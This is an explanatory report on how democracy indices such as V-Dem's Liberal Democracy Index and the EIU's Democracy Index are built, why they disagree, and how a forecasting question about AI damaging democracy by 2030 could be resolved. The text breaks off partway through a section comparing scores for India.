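# Measuring Whether AI Has Damaged Democracy: Indices, Attribution and Forecasting Questions

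## What would it mean for AI to have damaged democracy by a certain date?

Several organisations publish yearly scores of how democratic each country is, and many of those scores have fallen. Over the same years, artificial intelligence (AI), from face-recognition software to the language models behind chatbots, has spread into campaigning, policing and government. People disagree about whether AI is causing any of the decline. Settling this would require measuring democracy, showing that it has declined, and tracing at least part of the decline to AI rather than to the many other things that weaken democracies. Forecasters also ask whether the damage will have happened by a given date.

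Democracy means rule by the people, and scholars agree on little beyond that. *Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues 2026), the handbook of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), sorts the competing ideas of democracy into seven principles. Under the electoral principle, rulers answer to citizens through regular elections. V-Dem divides it into five parts: elected officials, the right of all adults to vote, clean elections, freedom of association, and freedom of expression with access to alternative sources of information. The liberal principle protects individuals and minorities against both the state and the majority, through civil liberties, the rule of law, and courts and legislatures that can stop the executive. A government that wins honest elections and then ignores its judges does well on the electoral principle and badly on the liberal one. V-Dem scores every country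 from 0 to 1 each year on both principles, and its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) is one such score. A yearly score that combines many indicators in this way is called a democracy index.

Democracies also rely on democratic norms, which are practices, written down or not, that people are expected to follow even if no law requires them. One example is conceding an election after losing it.

Democratic decline is usually called backsliding. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, defined it as the state-led weakening or removal of any political institution that sustains an existing democracy, and wrote that a term so broad "needs immediate specification to have practical meaning". The common modern form is what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders legally dismantle the checks on their own power one at a time. In Turkey, for example, a 2014 law let the justice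 minister appoint members of the body that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. V-Dem uses a wider term, autocratization, for any substantial move away from democracy, including in countries that are already autocracies. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, cite V-Dem figures showing that the average person in 2024 had about as much democracy as in 1985. Since 2009 more people have lived in autocratizing countries than in democratizing ones, so the decline began well before chatbots.

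A forecasting question asks people for probabilities of a future outcome, which are later scored. Metaculus, an online platform that collects such forecasts, likens a question's resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it, to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand the rules differently, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and suggests asking instead what score the country will get in a named democracy report in 2050. The exact wording also determines which events count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by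 the company Anthropic, but the order did not count because both models had already been released.

### One question, four decisions

The question "By 31 December 2030, will AI have caused large-scale damage to democratic norms?" has no resolution criteria, though most people could offer a probability without asking what it means. An invented case shows how much the missing criteria matter.

Ines and Tomas bet on the question in 2026, Ines on yes and Tomas on no. In 2028 a republic of ten million people elects a president. Days before the vote, a foreign group spreads AI-made recordings in which the leading candidate seems to take bribes. The constitutional court cancels the result and orders a new vote seven months later. The sitting president stays in office until then and uses emergency powers to make news sites apply for licences. The licensing rules are still in force at the end of 2030.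 The country's LDI fell from 0.62 for 2027 to 0.51 for 2029, the latest year available.

In January 2031 Ines asks Tomas to pay their bet. She argues that the country lost an election and the freedom of its press, and that neither would have happened without the recordings. Tomas refuses. He says the court did its job by catching the fraud and giving the voters a second ballot, and that the president, who had tried to license the press twice before, only used the recordings as a pretext. He adds that the country's ten million people are about one in eight hundred of the world's population.

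The case is plausible. George and Klaus describe a Russian operation that reportedly used AI and other digital tools to influence the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election. A court then voided the result, and the country voted again. Ines and Tomas agree on every event but disagree about four things that the question leaves open.

One unsettled point is which outcome counts. Ines points to the press and Tomas to the court, but the question refers only to "norms". Under Bermeo's definition, the forged recordings are not backsliding because a foreign group made them; backsliding starts when the president acts. *Defining Key Concepts*, from the election-support organisation IFES, extends the idea to processes, practices and norms as well as institutions. Someone resolving the question could look for a broken norm, a weakened institution or a lower score, and any of these can occur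 without the others.

Then there is size. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a ready-made answer, a five-step scale of harm from AI with a column for democratic norms:

| Level | Harm to democratic norms |
|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of democratic institutions |
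| 4. Severe | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian rule that becomes permanent |

The forged recordings alone reach level 2, labelled "minor". The licensing of the press may reach level 3. Whether Ines wins therefore depends on where "large-scale" begins, and below the top level the scale does not specify how many countries must be affected. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this scale with a panel of 272 experts in late 2025. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18.0% on average for AI-driven centralization of power and 12.8% for false information. Neither figure is the chance that democracy collapses, because the scale has ten columns and experts were told to use the worst level reached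 in any of them. An expert picturing a $100 billion financial loss and one picturing a dictatorship would both have answered "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different paths to the same level.

The word "caused" raises harder problems. A common test compares events with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the cause in question. Ines applies this test and concludes that the vote would not have been cancelled without the recordings. Tomas requires AI to be the main cause, and he thinks the president's ambitions were a bigger one. George and Klaus report a view among scholars that technology undermines elections only through its interaction with wider political conditions, which would not settle their disagreement. The word "AI" is no clearer. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction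 to a journal's special issue, notes that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, also drives most social media feeds. Some of the political harm that people blank on social media is therefore harm from AI if the term covers feeds, but not if it covers only systems that generate text, images and sound.

Finally, someone has to decide the outcome on some date. Ines and Tomas are judging their own bet. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a real bet, made in 2016 between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris, on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat by the end of 2021. Near the deadline nobody could say what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it. On Metaculus, only the administrators resolve questions. They can also declare a question ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, or annul it if events overturn one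 of its assumptions. In both cases nobody gets a score.

"By 31 December 2030" could mean that the damage has happened by then or that people can show it by then. V-Dem released its figures for 2025 in March 2026. On the same timetable, the figures for 2030 will appear in the spring of 2031, too late for the January argument. The 0.62 on which Ines relies could also change by the time anyone checks, because experts can revise their past ratings and new experts join every year. V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns against comparing scores across data releases for this reason.

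A forecasting question that resolves yes if a democracy index falls by a tenth would do so whether or not AI caused the fall. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks reviewers to check that a headline covers neither more nor less than the resolution criteria, and a headline about damage from AI would fail that check if the criteria mentioned only a score.

### Routes from AI to political harm

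The choice of outcome matters because AI could harm a democracy in several different ways. The evidence for these harms is uneven, and George and Klaus note that some observers think the fears about elections in 2024 were overblown. The discussion below covers how each harm would work, where it would appear first, and whether a yearly country score would reflect it.

The most discussed way AI could damage democracy is through its effect on voters. AI makes false recordings easy to produce, and it lets a campaign or a foreign state use personal data to tailor messages to each person. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* calls this tailoring "automated hyper-personalization" and treats it as the most significant thing AI adds to politics. The first harm is to elections and voters' access to accurate information. Democracy scores would reflect some of this. V-Dem rates how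 clean elections are, and its rating could well fall if an election were annulled or observers condemned widespread forgeries. But the score might not change if a chatbot persuaded a million people, one at a time, in a country with honest counting and a free press. It is also unclear whether that would be damage, since campaigns exist to persuade voters.

Surveillance and repression are easier to detect. The economist Page (2026) notes in *AI and democracy* that East Germany used around 90,000 employees of the Stasi, the secret police, and roughly 190,000 informants to watch about 16 million people, or one watcher for every sixty inhabitants. AI could monitor everyone's messages with far fewer people. The freedoms of expression and association are the first to suffer, and both feed directly into V-Dem's electoral score, so a democracy that used AI this way would probably show a drop. The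 score is less useful for detecting this in an autocracy. The leading example in the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* is the monitoring of the Uyghur population in Xinjiang, and China's score has little room left to fall. Effective surveillance may also stop protests before they begin, which leaves fewer arrests for a country expert to notice.

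Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Automating the executive branch would remove some of them. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is spread out today because economies, states and cultures depend on human labour, thought and consent. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, makes a similar case about armies, which need fewer citizens as weapons become autonomous. The damage would fall first on the least formal check on the executive, the expectation that officials will not carry out an unlawful order. A yearly score would probably reflect the damage late. Erdoğan's changes in Turkey went through parliament and referendums, where anyone could see them. If software replaced the civil servants who might have said no, the courts and the legislature would look the same as before until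 a leader gave an order that the old staff would have refused. The score could then fall very quickly.

The fourth route is economic. Von Knebel argues that elites extended the vote largely because they needed ordinary people as soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers. If machines do that work, their owners grow richer and workers lose bargaining power. Rulers could then behave like those of the Gulf states, who provide for their citizens without giving them much say. Von Knebel concedes that modern democracy is too young to supply much data, and cites OECD work that found no effect of AI on inequality between occupations and a reduction within them. The history also explains why rulers granted the vote better than it explains how they would take it from people who already have it. Political equality would suffer first, and V-Dem places that under a separate egalitarian principle with its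 own index. The LDI could therefore stay flat for years while elections remained clean and policy reflected the interests of fewer and fewer voters.

Loss of trust in evidence is the hardest of these harms to observe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a "loss of consensus reality", in which personalized misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts. In a 2025 Carnegie survey that George and Klaus describe, only 8% of Californians felt very confident that they could tell real content online from fake. The harm does not require a forgery, because a politician caught by a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The first norms to weaken would be resigning when the proof is clear and conceding when the count is done. None of the five parts of V-Dem's electoral score measures whether citizens believe true things. The score would change once a losing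 candidate's supporters stormed a counting centre, or a government used the confusion to close newspapers, and by then several other causes would also be involved.

### When AI helps

AI may also strengthen democracies. Page describes *Operação Serenata de Amor*, a 2016 Brazilian civic project whose software checked parliamentarians' expense claims and published the suspicious ones. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people, in which those who researched political questions with AI models got better at telling true statements from false, about as much as those who used ordinary internet searches. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) collect proposals for AI that checks facts during public debates, summarises what citizens have said, or helps people who don't know the official vocabulary make their case. They consider it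 too simple to ask whether AI is good or bad for democracy overall, and *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* likewise argues that this question misses the point.

That is a sensible position for a scholar, but a bet has to be settled one way or the other, and the measure behind it should at least be able to record a gain. MIT FutureTech's scale cannot, since its lowest level is "no impact". The LDI can rise as well as fall, although it would miss better-informed voters as easily as misled ones. The wording of the question has the same bias as the scale. If AI improved politics in forty countries and ruined it in three, Ines could still claim her money because of the three, and Tomas could reply that the world was better off overall. It is unclear from the wording whether "damage" means the harm alone or the harm minus the good.

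## How is a democracy index built?

The LDI of 0.62 that Ines relies on would have begun as answers to multiple-choice questions. V-Dem asks specialists on each country to pick the description that best fits its politics, corrects for differences between the specialists, and combines the results in several steps. Each step affects which kinds of damage show up in the final score and how large they look.

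### From five opinions to one number

An indicator describes one feature of a country's politics in one year. Observable indicators need little judgement. For example, V-Dem's staff look up what share of adults may legally vote. Most of the indicators behind the LDI are expert-coded, meaning that country specialists judge how things work in practice. Coppedge and colleagues aim for at least five experts per question for each country, and recruited 5.1 on average for the 2026 release. Three of the five should be citizens or permanent residents of the country, and V-Dem turns away people with close ties to a party or to senior officials. The experts work alone, and V-Dem keeps their names secret, partly because taking part is dangerous in some countries.

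One question is about violence between civilians at a national election. The experts choose among five answers, numbered 0 to 4, where 0 means widespread violence with many deaths or refugees, 2 means limited outbursts for a day or two in a small part of the country, and 4 means no such violence. These numbers only rank the answers, so the step from 0 to 1 may be much bigger than the step from 3 to 4. Each expert also rates their own confidence from 1 to 100.

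Experts also use the same words differently. Suppose five of them rate the 2028 election in Ines and Tomas's republic, and three answer 2, one answers 3 and one answers 1. The expert who answered 1 may have seen violence that the others missed, or may be a stricter judge. V-Dem separates these possibilities with a measurement model, a statistical model that treats every rating as an imperfect report of an underlying level of violence on a continuous scale. The model estimates where on that scale each expert switches from one answer to the next, and how reliable each expert's answers are. A rating from an erratic expert then carries less weight, and a 1 from a strict expert may mean the same as a 2 from a lenient one.

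Five people's ratings of a single country aren't enough for the model to estimate how strict each person is. Some 600 experts have therefore rated more than one country, which helps the model link the standards used in different countries. V-Dem also asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented cases. Since everybody reads the same description, any difference in the ratings must come from the raters.

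For each indicator, country and year, the model assigns probabilities to a range of possible values. V-Dem publishes the median and an interval that contains 68% of the probability. This interval is narrower than the 95% interval common in the social sciences, and there is about a one in three chance that the true value lies outside it. The interval widens when the experts disagree or when there are few of them.

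V-Dem then groups related indicators. Eight of them, from vote buying to the independence of the election authority, make up the clean elections score. V-Dem sets their weights using factor analysis rather than by hand. This technique estimates a single hidden quantity behind several measurements that tend to rise and fall together, and the indicators that track that quantity most closely get the most weight. V-Dem (2026) lists the proportion of each indicator's variation that is not shared with the others in its group. This is 0.64 for violence between civilians at elections, so that indicator gets fairly little weight, and 0.30 for the overall judgement of whether the election was free and fair.

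The differences are larger in the freedom of association score. The unshared part is only 0.02 for the independence of opposition parties and 0.04 for whether several parties compete, compared with 0.45 for the repression of civic groups. A government that used AI surveillance to harass campaigners but left opposition parties alone would probably change this score only slightly.

The factor analysis gives results on an open-ended scale, which V-Dem converts to a range from 0 to 1 using the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. A drop from 1 to 0 on the open scale lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.50, but an equal drop from 3 to 2 lowers it only from 0.999 to 0.977. When a country starts near the top, the first damage is therefore hard to spot in the published score, even if the experts noticed it.

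Two rules about time also matter to anyone with a deadline. Most of the indicators of clean elections exist only for election years, so V-Dem repeats their values until the next vote, according to its codebook. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, found that the electoral parts of the US score held steady in 2025 while the score for legislative constraints on the president lost a third of its value. The US held no national election in 2025, so this rule explains much of why its clean elections score in particular held steady. The second rule is that each yearly score is an average over the days of the year. If a president disabled the courts on 1 October, and the experts entered that date, only about a quarter of the fall would show up in that year's score.

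### The two formulas

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) combines the five parts of the electoral principle: elected officials (O), suffrage (S), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A) and freedom of expression (E). Each has a score from 0 to 1.

EDI = ½ × (O × S × C × A × E) + ½ × (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + E/4)

The right-hand half is a weighted average, so a high score can make up for a low one. Coppedge and colleagues defend this with the example of Switzerland before 1971, where women could not vote in national elections but people could organise, protest and read a free press. That made it more democratic than Mussolini's Italy, where they could do none of these things. The left-hand half multiplies the five scores, so a very low value on any of them pulls the product towards zero. The reasoning is that a universal right to vote is worth little if the opposition can't stand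 for election. V-Dem's team had no strong reason to prefer either view, so they gave the two halves equal weight.

Elected officials (O) and suffrage (S) have half the weight of the other components in the average because a country can score well on them through formal rules alone. The score for elected officials even counts sham elections. An autocracy that holds such elections and lets every adult vote could score 1 on both. If it scored 0.2 on each of the other three components, its weighted average would be 0.40, which looks respectable, but its product would be only 0.008, and its EDI would be 0.20.

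In a more democratic country, O and S might be 1 and the other three 0.9. The product is then 0.73, the average is 0.925, and the EDI is 0.83. If the government restricts the press and E falls to 0.6 while the other scores stay the same, the EDI falls to 0.67.

The LDI combines the EDI with a liberal component (L), which is the plain average of three further scores: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. If P stands for the EDI raised to the power 1.585, the formula is:

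LDI = 0.25 × P + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P × L

V-Dem's team chose the exponent so that a country with an EDI of 0.5, roughly the point at which people start to call a country an electoral democracy, and a perfect liberal component would get an LDI of exactly 0.5. Without the exponent, it would get 0.625. Raising the EDI to a power above 1 lowers it, by a larger proportion when it is low, so good courts can't raise the LDI of a country with poor elections very much.

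Now hold the EDI at 0.85, which makes P equal to 0.773, and let the liberal component fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

| Part of the formula | L = 0.9 | L = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × P | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 0.25 × L | 0.225 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 × P × L | 0.348 | 0.232 |
| LDI | 0.766 | 0.575 |

The index loses 0.19, a quarter of its value, although elections, parties and the press did not change. The multiplied term accounts for 0.116 of the loss and the plain L term for 0.075. Because of the multiplied term, weaker checks on the executive lower the index more where elections are fairer. In a country with an EDI of 0.3, the same fall in the liberal component would take the LDI from 0.33 to 0.23, a loss of only 0.10.

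A fall of 0.3 in the liberal component (L) is large. Because L is an average of three scores, all three could have dropped by 0.3, or one could have dropped from 0.9 to zero while the other two stayed the same. V-Dem sets the score for legislative constraints to zero when a country has no legislature, so a ruler who abolished parliament but left the courts and civil liberties alone would lower L by 0.3 if the legislative score had been 0.9. If that score instead fell from 0.9 to 0.6, a loss on the scale that Nord and colleagues found in the United States, and everything else in the example stayed the same, L would fall by 0.1 and the LDI by about 0.06.

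Coppedge and colleagues compared their EDI with several alternatives, including a pure average and a pure product, and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. Countries that score well under one formula therefore score well under the others. But forecasting questions often depend on the size of a change, which can differ substantially between formulas. In the example, the LDI would fall by 0.15 if it were a simple average of the EDI and the liberal component, and by 0.26 if it were their product. A question on whether the LDI will drop by at least 0.2 would resolve yes under the product, but no under the average or V-Dem's formula.

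The index also can't show which part of a democracy was damaged, since many combinations of damage lead to the same figure. Suppose that in 2027 the republic in the invented case had an EDI of 0.80 and a liberal component of 0.74, which gives the LDI of 0.62. The LDI would fall to the later figure of 0.51 if the liberal component dropped to 0.56 with elections and the press untouched, or if the EDI dropped to 0.67 with the courts untouched. Ines blames the licensing of news sites, which belongs under freedom of expression and therefore in the EDI. The LDI alone can't confirm this, but V-Dem also publishes the component scores, which she and Tomas could check.

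### Four other indices

The US Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) presents V-Dem's index alongside those of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), Freedom House and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It uses the EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* and Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026*, which both describe 2025 despite the different years in their titles.

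The EIU, the research arm of the group that publishes *The Economist*, scores countries on 60 questions. Its own analysts answer most of them, and opinion surveys such as the World Values Survey supply some of the rest. Each answer earns 0 or 1, or on many questions 0.5. The questions fall into five categories, which cover civil liberties, political culture, how elections and party competition work, how well the government functions, and how much citizens take part in politics. The EIU converts each category to a score from 0 to 10, then subtracts up to a point if the country falls short on one of a few critical questions, such as whether national elections are free and fair. The overall score is the unweighted average of the five category scores.

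Because the categories have equal weights, a question counts for more in a category with fewer questions. Political culture has 8 questions and civil liberties has 17, so a political culture question is worth up to 0.25 points on the final index and a civil liberties question up to 0.12. A one-point fall could come from four political culture answers going from 1 to 0, or from eight or nine civil liberties answers doing so. The EIU labels countries above 8 full democracies, those above 6 and up to 8 flawed democracies, those above 4 and up to 6 hybrid regimes, and the rest authoritarian. One point is half the width of each of the two middle ranges. A fall of 0.01 can change a country's label if its score is just above a threshold, and a fall of 1.9 can leave the label unchanged if the score stays within the same range.

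Freedom House, an American non-profit, measures political rights and civil liberties rather than democracy as such. Staff and outside analysts propose scores and defend them in meetings with regional advisers until the group agrees. They answer 10 questions on political rights and 15 on civil liberties, each worth 0 to 4 points, for a total of 100. Civil liberties carry 60% of the weight only because there are more questions about them. An extra question lets the reviewers deduct points when a government deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a territory. A table converts the two subtotals into the label Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

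A one-point change on this scale is easier to interpret than a change in any other index here, because it means the reviewers moved one answer by one step. They start from last year's score and normally change it only because of something that happened during the year, so it is easy to ask which event lowered a country's score. However, slow erosion may go unrecorded for a while if no single event justifies a change.

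Polity, from the Center for Systemic Peace in the US, is older and simpler. A small team of coders rated how a country chose its chief executive, how much other institutions constrained that person, and how openly people could compete for political influence. Fixed rules turned the ratings into a democracy score and an autocracy score, each from 0 to 10. The Polity score is the democracy score minus the autocracy score, so it runs from −10 to +10, and 6 or above usually counts as democracy. Constraints on the executive can earn 4 of the 10 democracy points, the most of any feature. The right to vote earns none, so Switzerland scores +10 even for the decades before women could vote there. V-Dem's team used this case to explain its own formula.

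A one-point change in Polity means that some rating moved a step, but a fall from 10 to 9 need not be as serious as one from 6 to 5. *Replicating and extending the UD scores*, which documents a program that merges many indices into one, therefore treats Polity's 21 possible scores as ranks, without assuming that the gaps between them are equal. Polity's last full release ends in 2018, so it can't be used for questions about recent AI.

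International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, mostly recombines data that others have collected, much of it from V-Dem. Its *Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (2025) groups indicators into subattributes, and those into four broad attributes of democracy: representation, rights, rule of law and participation. Some attributes have an extra layer in between. International IDEA weights the indicators with statistical models much like V-Dem's. Each attribute has its own score from 0, the worst performance in the dataset, to 1, the best, so a fall of 0.1 is a tenth of the distance between the two. International IDEA publishes no overall score, so a country can fall on rights and rise on participation in the same year without being rated more or less democratic overall.

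International IDEA's indices share people with V-Dem as well as data. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (2026) credits the method to Svend-Erik Skaaning, a project manager at V-Dem, and Claudiu Tufis, and thanks an early advisory board that included V-Dem's Michael Coppedge and Staffan Lindberg. If Ines cited a fall in International IDEA's figures as independent confirmation of a fall in V-Dem's, Tomas could fairly reply that she was counting many of the same expert answers twice.

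### Questions about AI

None of the indicators behind the EDI or the LDI concerns AI, partly by design. Coppedge and colleagues exclude possible causes of democracy, such as economic development, from their measure of it, and AI belongs among them. If an index lowered a country's score for using AI, the score could not be used as evidence that AI had harmed the country's democracy.

Freedom House and the EIU have no question that names AI either, though each has one related to its effects. Freedom House's reviewers judge whether people can voice political opinions without fear of surveillance or retribution, a question worth 4 points out of 100. The EIU has a question on political restrictions on internet access, worth 0.12 points out of 10.

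The closest match is the Digital Society Project, a separate survey that uses V-Dem's experts and measurement model to rate countries for every year since 2000. Facebook paid for part of the initial data collection. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) lists questions on disinformation, online freedom, regulation, polarization and social division. No question has AI in its title, and the questions on disinformation, monitoring and censorship do not mention it at all, but several cover activities that AI makes easier.

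| Topic | What the experts rate | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| Government disinformation | How often the government misleads its own people on social media | On all key political issues |
| Foreign disinformation | How routinely foreign governments do the same to this country | On all key political issues |
| Monitoring | How much political content on social media the government watches | Virtually all content |
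| Censorship of posts | How far the government deletes or filters political posts | It blocks every platform |
| Website filtering | How often the government blocks political information online | Regularly, sparing only pro-government sites |

The survey also covers false information spread by parties, political advertisements bought by foreign governments, and governments' ability to block websites. The question about blocking websites is useful for early warning because it can pick up a new tool of control before anyone uses it. Mechkova and colleagues report that the model did not produce stable estimates for part of the advertising question in the 2026 release, and they advise caution.

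AI would probably affect ratings most on the monitoring question. A government that now follows key political issues about half the time could use AI to monitor virtually all content, which would lower its rating by two steps. The disinformation questions are less sensitive because their answers are based on how many political issues the government lies about, regardless of the number and quality of its messages. If a government already lies about every key issue, its rating stays the same even if AI lets it publish ten times as many false posts, each tailored to its reader.

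The codebook's definitions also exclude some uses of AI. The disinformation questions concern social media, which the codebook defines as platforms where ordinary people share content with networks of other people. A chatbot that persuades users in private conversation does not fit that definition. Neither does a phone call in a cloned voice, since the codebook also excludes traditional voice telephone from its definition of the internet. The forged recordings in the republic's 2028 election would count if they spread on social media and the foreign group worked for a government. If the group was a criminal gang with no government link, the question on foreign governments would not cover them.

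None of these ratings enters the EDI or the LDI. Two of the indicators in the freedom of expression score deal specifically with print and broadcast media, and V-Dem uses its rating of internet censorship only in its separate accountability indices. A country could go from no monitoring of social media to total monitoring without any direct effect on its LDI. The index would fall only if the experts also lowered their ratings on older questions, such as how freely people discuss politics or how often journalists face harassment.

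## Why do the indices disagree about the same country in the same year?

In March 2026 V-Dem reported that the average person had no more democracy than in 1978, and that 44 countries were autocratizing. The EIU's *Democracy Index 2025*, which covers the same year, concluded that global democracy had stabilized after eight years of decline. Almost three quarters of its 167 countries had improved or stayed the same, with the United States as the glaring exception. Freedom House reported a twentieth consecutive year of decline in global freedom, according to *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says*, a summary by the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* found that more countries declined than advanced for the eleventh year running, but that 81% of indicators across all countries did not change.

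Much of the conflict between V-Dem and the EIU disappears when both averages count every country equally. Between 2024 and 2025, V-Dem's average LDI fell from 0.374 to 0.372, while the EIU's average rose by 0.02 on a ten-point scale. Each change was a fifth of one per cent of the scale. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators give the V-Dem figures in a commentary at the back of the report by Nord and colleagues. They add that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their LDI that year.

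The small rise in the EIU's average also comes mostly from two countries. Gabon gained 1.31 points after returning to civilian rule, and Bolivia gained 1.12 after its first free and fair elections in nearly two decades. Together, these gains add about 0.015 to the average across 167 countries. The EIU's chief economist writes that the picture looks meaningfully different without the United States, but this can't be true of the average, because a fall of 0.2 points in one country lowers it by only about 0.001.

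### Weights and time spans

V-Dem's nearly flat average and its "1978" result differ in how much each country counts. Nord and colleagues publish the world average of the LDI with four sets of weights.

| What each country's weight depends on | The 2025 level compared with the past | Fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | Back to 1995 | 10% since 2012 |
| Population | Back to 1978 | 30% since 2003 |
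| Territory | Back to 1989 | Not stated |
| Size of the economy | Lowest in over 50 years | More than 36% since 2000 |

They prefer population weights because democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people have it. In their view, progress in the Seychelles does not make up for decline in India. The four principal investigators prefer to weight countries equally because a few very populous countries can otherwise drive the whole trend. They describe some of the report's conclusions as "overstated and lacking in nuance" but do not dispute the data.

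Weighting a regional average by population can change whether it rises or falls. In the EIU's figures for North America, Canada's score rose by 0.4 to 9.08 and the US score fell by 0.2 to 7.65. The EIU takes the plain average of the two, so its regional score rose from 8.27 to 8.37. Weighted by population (about 343 million in the US and 41 million in Canada), the regional score would have fallen by about 0.14.

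An equal-weight average describes the typical government, and a population-weighted average describes the typical person. Both are valid, because a question about damage to democracy could reasonably mean either. The choice hardly matters for a small country, which has little effect on either average. If the LDI of Ines and Tomas's republic fell by 0.11, V-Dem's equal-weight average would fall by about 0.0006, and the population-weighted average by less than a quarter of that.

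V-Dem's count of 44 autocratizing countries covers more than one year. It includes countries whose EDI starts to fall by more than 0.01 in a year and whose falls add up to more than 0.1. Cambodia's decline began around 2015 and consisted of small steps, but the country joined the list only with the 2025 data. Romania is on the list even though its LDI rose slightly in 2025. The EIU's claim that three quarters of countries improved or held steady compares 2025 with 2024 alone. A country can therefore be among both V-Dem's 44 and the EIU's three quarters without either organisation being wrong.

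In Western Europe, for example, the EIU found that 19 of the 21 countries it covers improved or held steady in 2025. Sweden was one of the two that declined, so at most one of Italy and the United Kingdom could have declined. V-Dem added both countries to its list of autocratizing countries that year, for declines that began in 2021 and 2020 respectively.

The principal investigators object that the start and end dates of such episodes are arbitrary, and they prefer to compare all countries over the same period. The objection is fair, but it changes the result less than one might expect. Nord and colleagues also compare 2025 directly with 2015, and find that the LDI worsened substantially and significantly in 48 countries, improved in 15, and did neither in the other 116. Both methods therefore show a decline over the decade, but the change in a single year is close to zero outside a handful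 of countries.

### The United States in 2025

The US is one of that handful, and the indices disagree about how far it fell. Its LDI fell 24% in one year, from 0.75 to 0.57, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Its EIU score fell 2.5%, from 7.85 to 7.65, and its rank fell from 28th to 34th of 167. As a share of each scale, V-Dem's drop was nine times the EIU's. V-Dem also moved the US from liberal democracy to electoral democracy, while the EIU kept it among the flawed democracies, where it has been since 2016. International IDEA singled out the US as the most prominent example of a weakening rule of law.

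The EIU and V-Dem describe many of the same events, including the pardons for those convicted over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, the lawsuits against newspapers and the mass departures from the civil service. They also largely agree about the courts. The EIU credits judges with limiting the damage, and V-Dem's score for judicial constraints on the executive fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Their scores differ mainly because of what else each index contains and how finely its questions can register a change.

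V-Dem recorded the largest fall in its score for legislative constraints, from 0.86 to 0.61. Its experts now judge that Congress is unlikely to question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive. The score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73. These scores make up a large part of the LDI, and its formula amplifies their fall. The EDI fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and the published LDI scores imply that the liberal component fell from about 0.89 to 0.75. A plain average of the two would have fallen by 0.12, instead of the LDI's 0.18.

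The 2025 decline in the EIU's score for the United States may amount to one and a half points out of a possible 60. The score for the functioning of government fell from 6.43 to 5.71. That category has 14 questions, so the drop equals one point, for example two answers that each slipped from 1 to 0.5. The EIU attributes this to less transparency and a less effective civil service. If the scores for elections, participation and political culture stayed the same, the rest of the decline matches half a point lost among the 17 questions on civil liberties.

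That seems too little for the events the EIU's own analysts list under civil liberties, including the use of troops against protesters, repeated denials of legal rights in immigration cases and threats to broadcasters' licences. Because each question has only three possible answers, a large deterioration may lower the score by half a point or not at all. V-Dem's continuous scale can follow a decline more closely.

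The EIU also measures things that V-Dem leaves out of the LDI, such as turnout, public confidence in government and political culture, so gains in these can raise a country's EIU score without directly raising its LDI. Denmark climbed from seventh to third place in the EIU's ranking because public confidence rose after its government's stand-off with the US over Greenland. Canada's gain came partly from a popular new prime minister. Romania's score rose from 5.99 to 6.11 because of strong turnout, although the EIU had earlier questioned how fair and transparent the country's elections were.

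This difference could matter in either direction when measuring harm from AI. If synthetic media destroyed people's trust in their institutions, the EIU's score would probably fall before the LDI did. But a government that used AI to make itself popular could raise its EIU score, as long as nothing else got worse.

### India and the line between democracy and autocracy

V-Dem and the EIU agree that democracy in India is declining, but they classify the country differently. V-Dem gives India an LDI of 0.26, ranks it 105th, and classes it as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections without enough freedom of expression, freedom of association or fairness to make them democratic. The EIU gives it 6.96 out of 10, ranks it 47th, and classes it as a flawed democracy, as it does the United States.

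| | V-Dem | EIU |
|---|---|---|
| Score for 2025 | 0.26 out of 1 | 6.96 out of 10 |
| Rank | 105th of 179 | 47th of 167 |
| Recent change | Down 0.31 since 2008 | Down 0.33 since 2024 |
| Label | Electoral autocracy | Flawed democracy |

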